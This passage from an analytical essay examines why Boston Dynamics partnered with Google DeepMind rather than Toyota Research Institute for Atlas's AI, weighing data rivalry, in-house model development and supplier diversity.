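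The best argument concerns data. In 2024, the joint team was studying how a humanoid could learn from demonstrations, which it could do with Spot parts in a workshop. Training Atlas for Hyundai's assembly lines, however, would produce recordings of Hyundai's parts, the order in which they arrive and the places where work goes wrong. Hyundai would have an obvious reason to keep those recordings from a Toyota-owned laboratory. Toyota might not want to pay researchers to make a competitor's factories more efficient, and it now has Walden's robots in one of its own plants.

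The timing only partly fits this explanation. Boston Dynamics signed with TRI more than three years after Hyundai took control of it, so Hyundai's rivalry with Toyota did not prevent joint research. By January 2026, though, Atlas had become a product with Hyundai as its first customer.

DeepMind also carries some risk for Hyundai. Its models have run at Mercedes-Benz, another carmaker. If DeepMind can use what it learns from Atlas in its general models, Hyundai's competitors could get some of the benefit through Apptronik's robots. Hyundai could limit this by contract, but it could have asked TRI for similar limits. Ownership still matters because Toyota would gain directly from seeing how Hyundai builds cars, while Google mainly wants better models.

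A simpler explanation than rivalry is that Boston Dynamics chose DeepMind because it wanted a model with broad general knowledge, and TRI had nothing comparable to DeepMind's. Even if rivalry was not the reason, it may have made the decision easier or made the Toyota work harder to continue afterward.

### Three readings of these decisions

One interpretation is that Boston Dynamics now gets its robots' intelligence from outside and concentrates on their bodies. Alberto Rodriguez, its director of robot behavior for Atlas, said it needed a partner to develop new vision-language-action models (VLAs). It sent DeepMind part of a year's limited production of robots. It has lost its technology chief, its research chief and other senior engineers, and it is losing money while its owner waits for robots. A paid service for Spot already relies on DeepMind's embodied reasoning model (ER). According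 to press coverage that Boston Dynamics republished, Spot's software first used that model in updates shipped in 2025, before the partnership existed.

Boston Dynamics appears to be still making models of its own. The main evidence is that nobody has shown a Gemini model running Atlas, and every policy that has publicly controlled the robot came from Boston Dynamics or from work in which its engineers took part. Boston Dynamics also announced joint research at both its own sites and Google DeepMind's, which is more than a customer buying a finished product would need. The person hired to run Boston Dynamics previously led Amazon's work on foundation models, which would be an odd choice if the company had given up on making models.

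Figure, another American humanoid maker, made a clearer decision in February 2025, when its chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended a roughly year-old collaboration with OpenAI and said that Figure had made a breakthrough with AI it had built itself. He argued that a robot maker can't outsource its AI for the same reason that it can't outsource its hardware. Yet Figure built Helix, the VLA it introduced later that month, on an openly available vision-language model, so it still relied on general knowledge from a model someone else had trained. 易玉琴 reports that Figure's robots have carried more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant.

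Boston Dynamics may be trying a middle course, keeping control of movement and factory data while adding an outside model for reasoning. It already divides the work on Spot this way. The RMAC would let the company and its parent keep control of Atlas's factory data, and Jackowski's emphasis on engineering the whole robot as one product also suggests this approach. According to 具身志, Boston Dynamics moved final assembly into its own factory because outside manufacturers could not keep up with its design changes. Training policies for a new humanoid involves at least as many changes, which would be a similar reason to keep that work in-house.

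For Atlas, however, the announced plan goes beyond reasoning to developing VLAs. If DeepMind trains those models and Boston Dynamics can only send in examples, DeepMind will control the skills as well as the planning, and Boston Dynamics will control only the balance controller underneath. If Boston Dynamics' engineers can train and modify the VLA themselves, they will have roughly the position they had with TRI. The companies have not said which arrangement they chose. The choice matters more than who makes the ER model, because a planner that exchanges text with the rest of the system is fairly easy to replace.

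Boston Dynamics may also be keeping several suppliers deliberately. Between October 2024 and January 2026, it announced partnerships with TRI, the Robotics and AI Institute and DeepMind, tested DeepMind's ER model while still working on the LBM, and used Nvidia's chips and software. Crowe still listed TRI and the institute as collaborators when the DeepMind partnership began.

Having several suppliers protects a company only if one can take over another's job. Nvidia's chips cannot replace DeepMind's reasoning model, and the RAI Institute's reinforcement learning does not give Atlas general knowledge. TRI's large behavior model (LBM) and DeepMind's vision-language-action model (VLA) were the clearest case of two suppliers for the same job, but there have been fewer public signs of the Toyota work since January 2026. Boston Dynamics could turn to GR00T or an open model such as π0.5, but it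 has not publicly shown either running Atlas. DeepMind is the only supplier it has named for general reasoning.

A stock market listing could settle much of this. Star News Korea reports that Hyundai has set up a team under Jang and is preparing to list Boston Dynamics on Nasdaq, although 易玉琴 considers a listing in 2027 unlikely. U.S. rules require companies that sell shares to the public to describe their main risks and file the contracts on which their business substantially depends, with some commercial terms blacked out. Investors would then learn whether Boston Dynamics counts the DeepMind agreement among those contracts.
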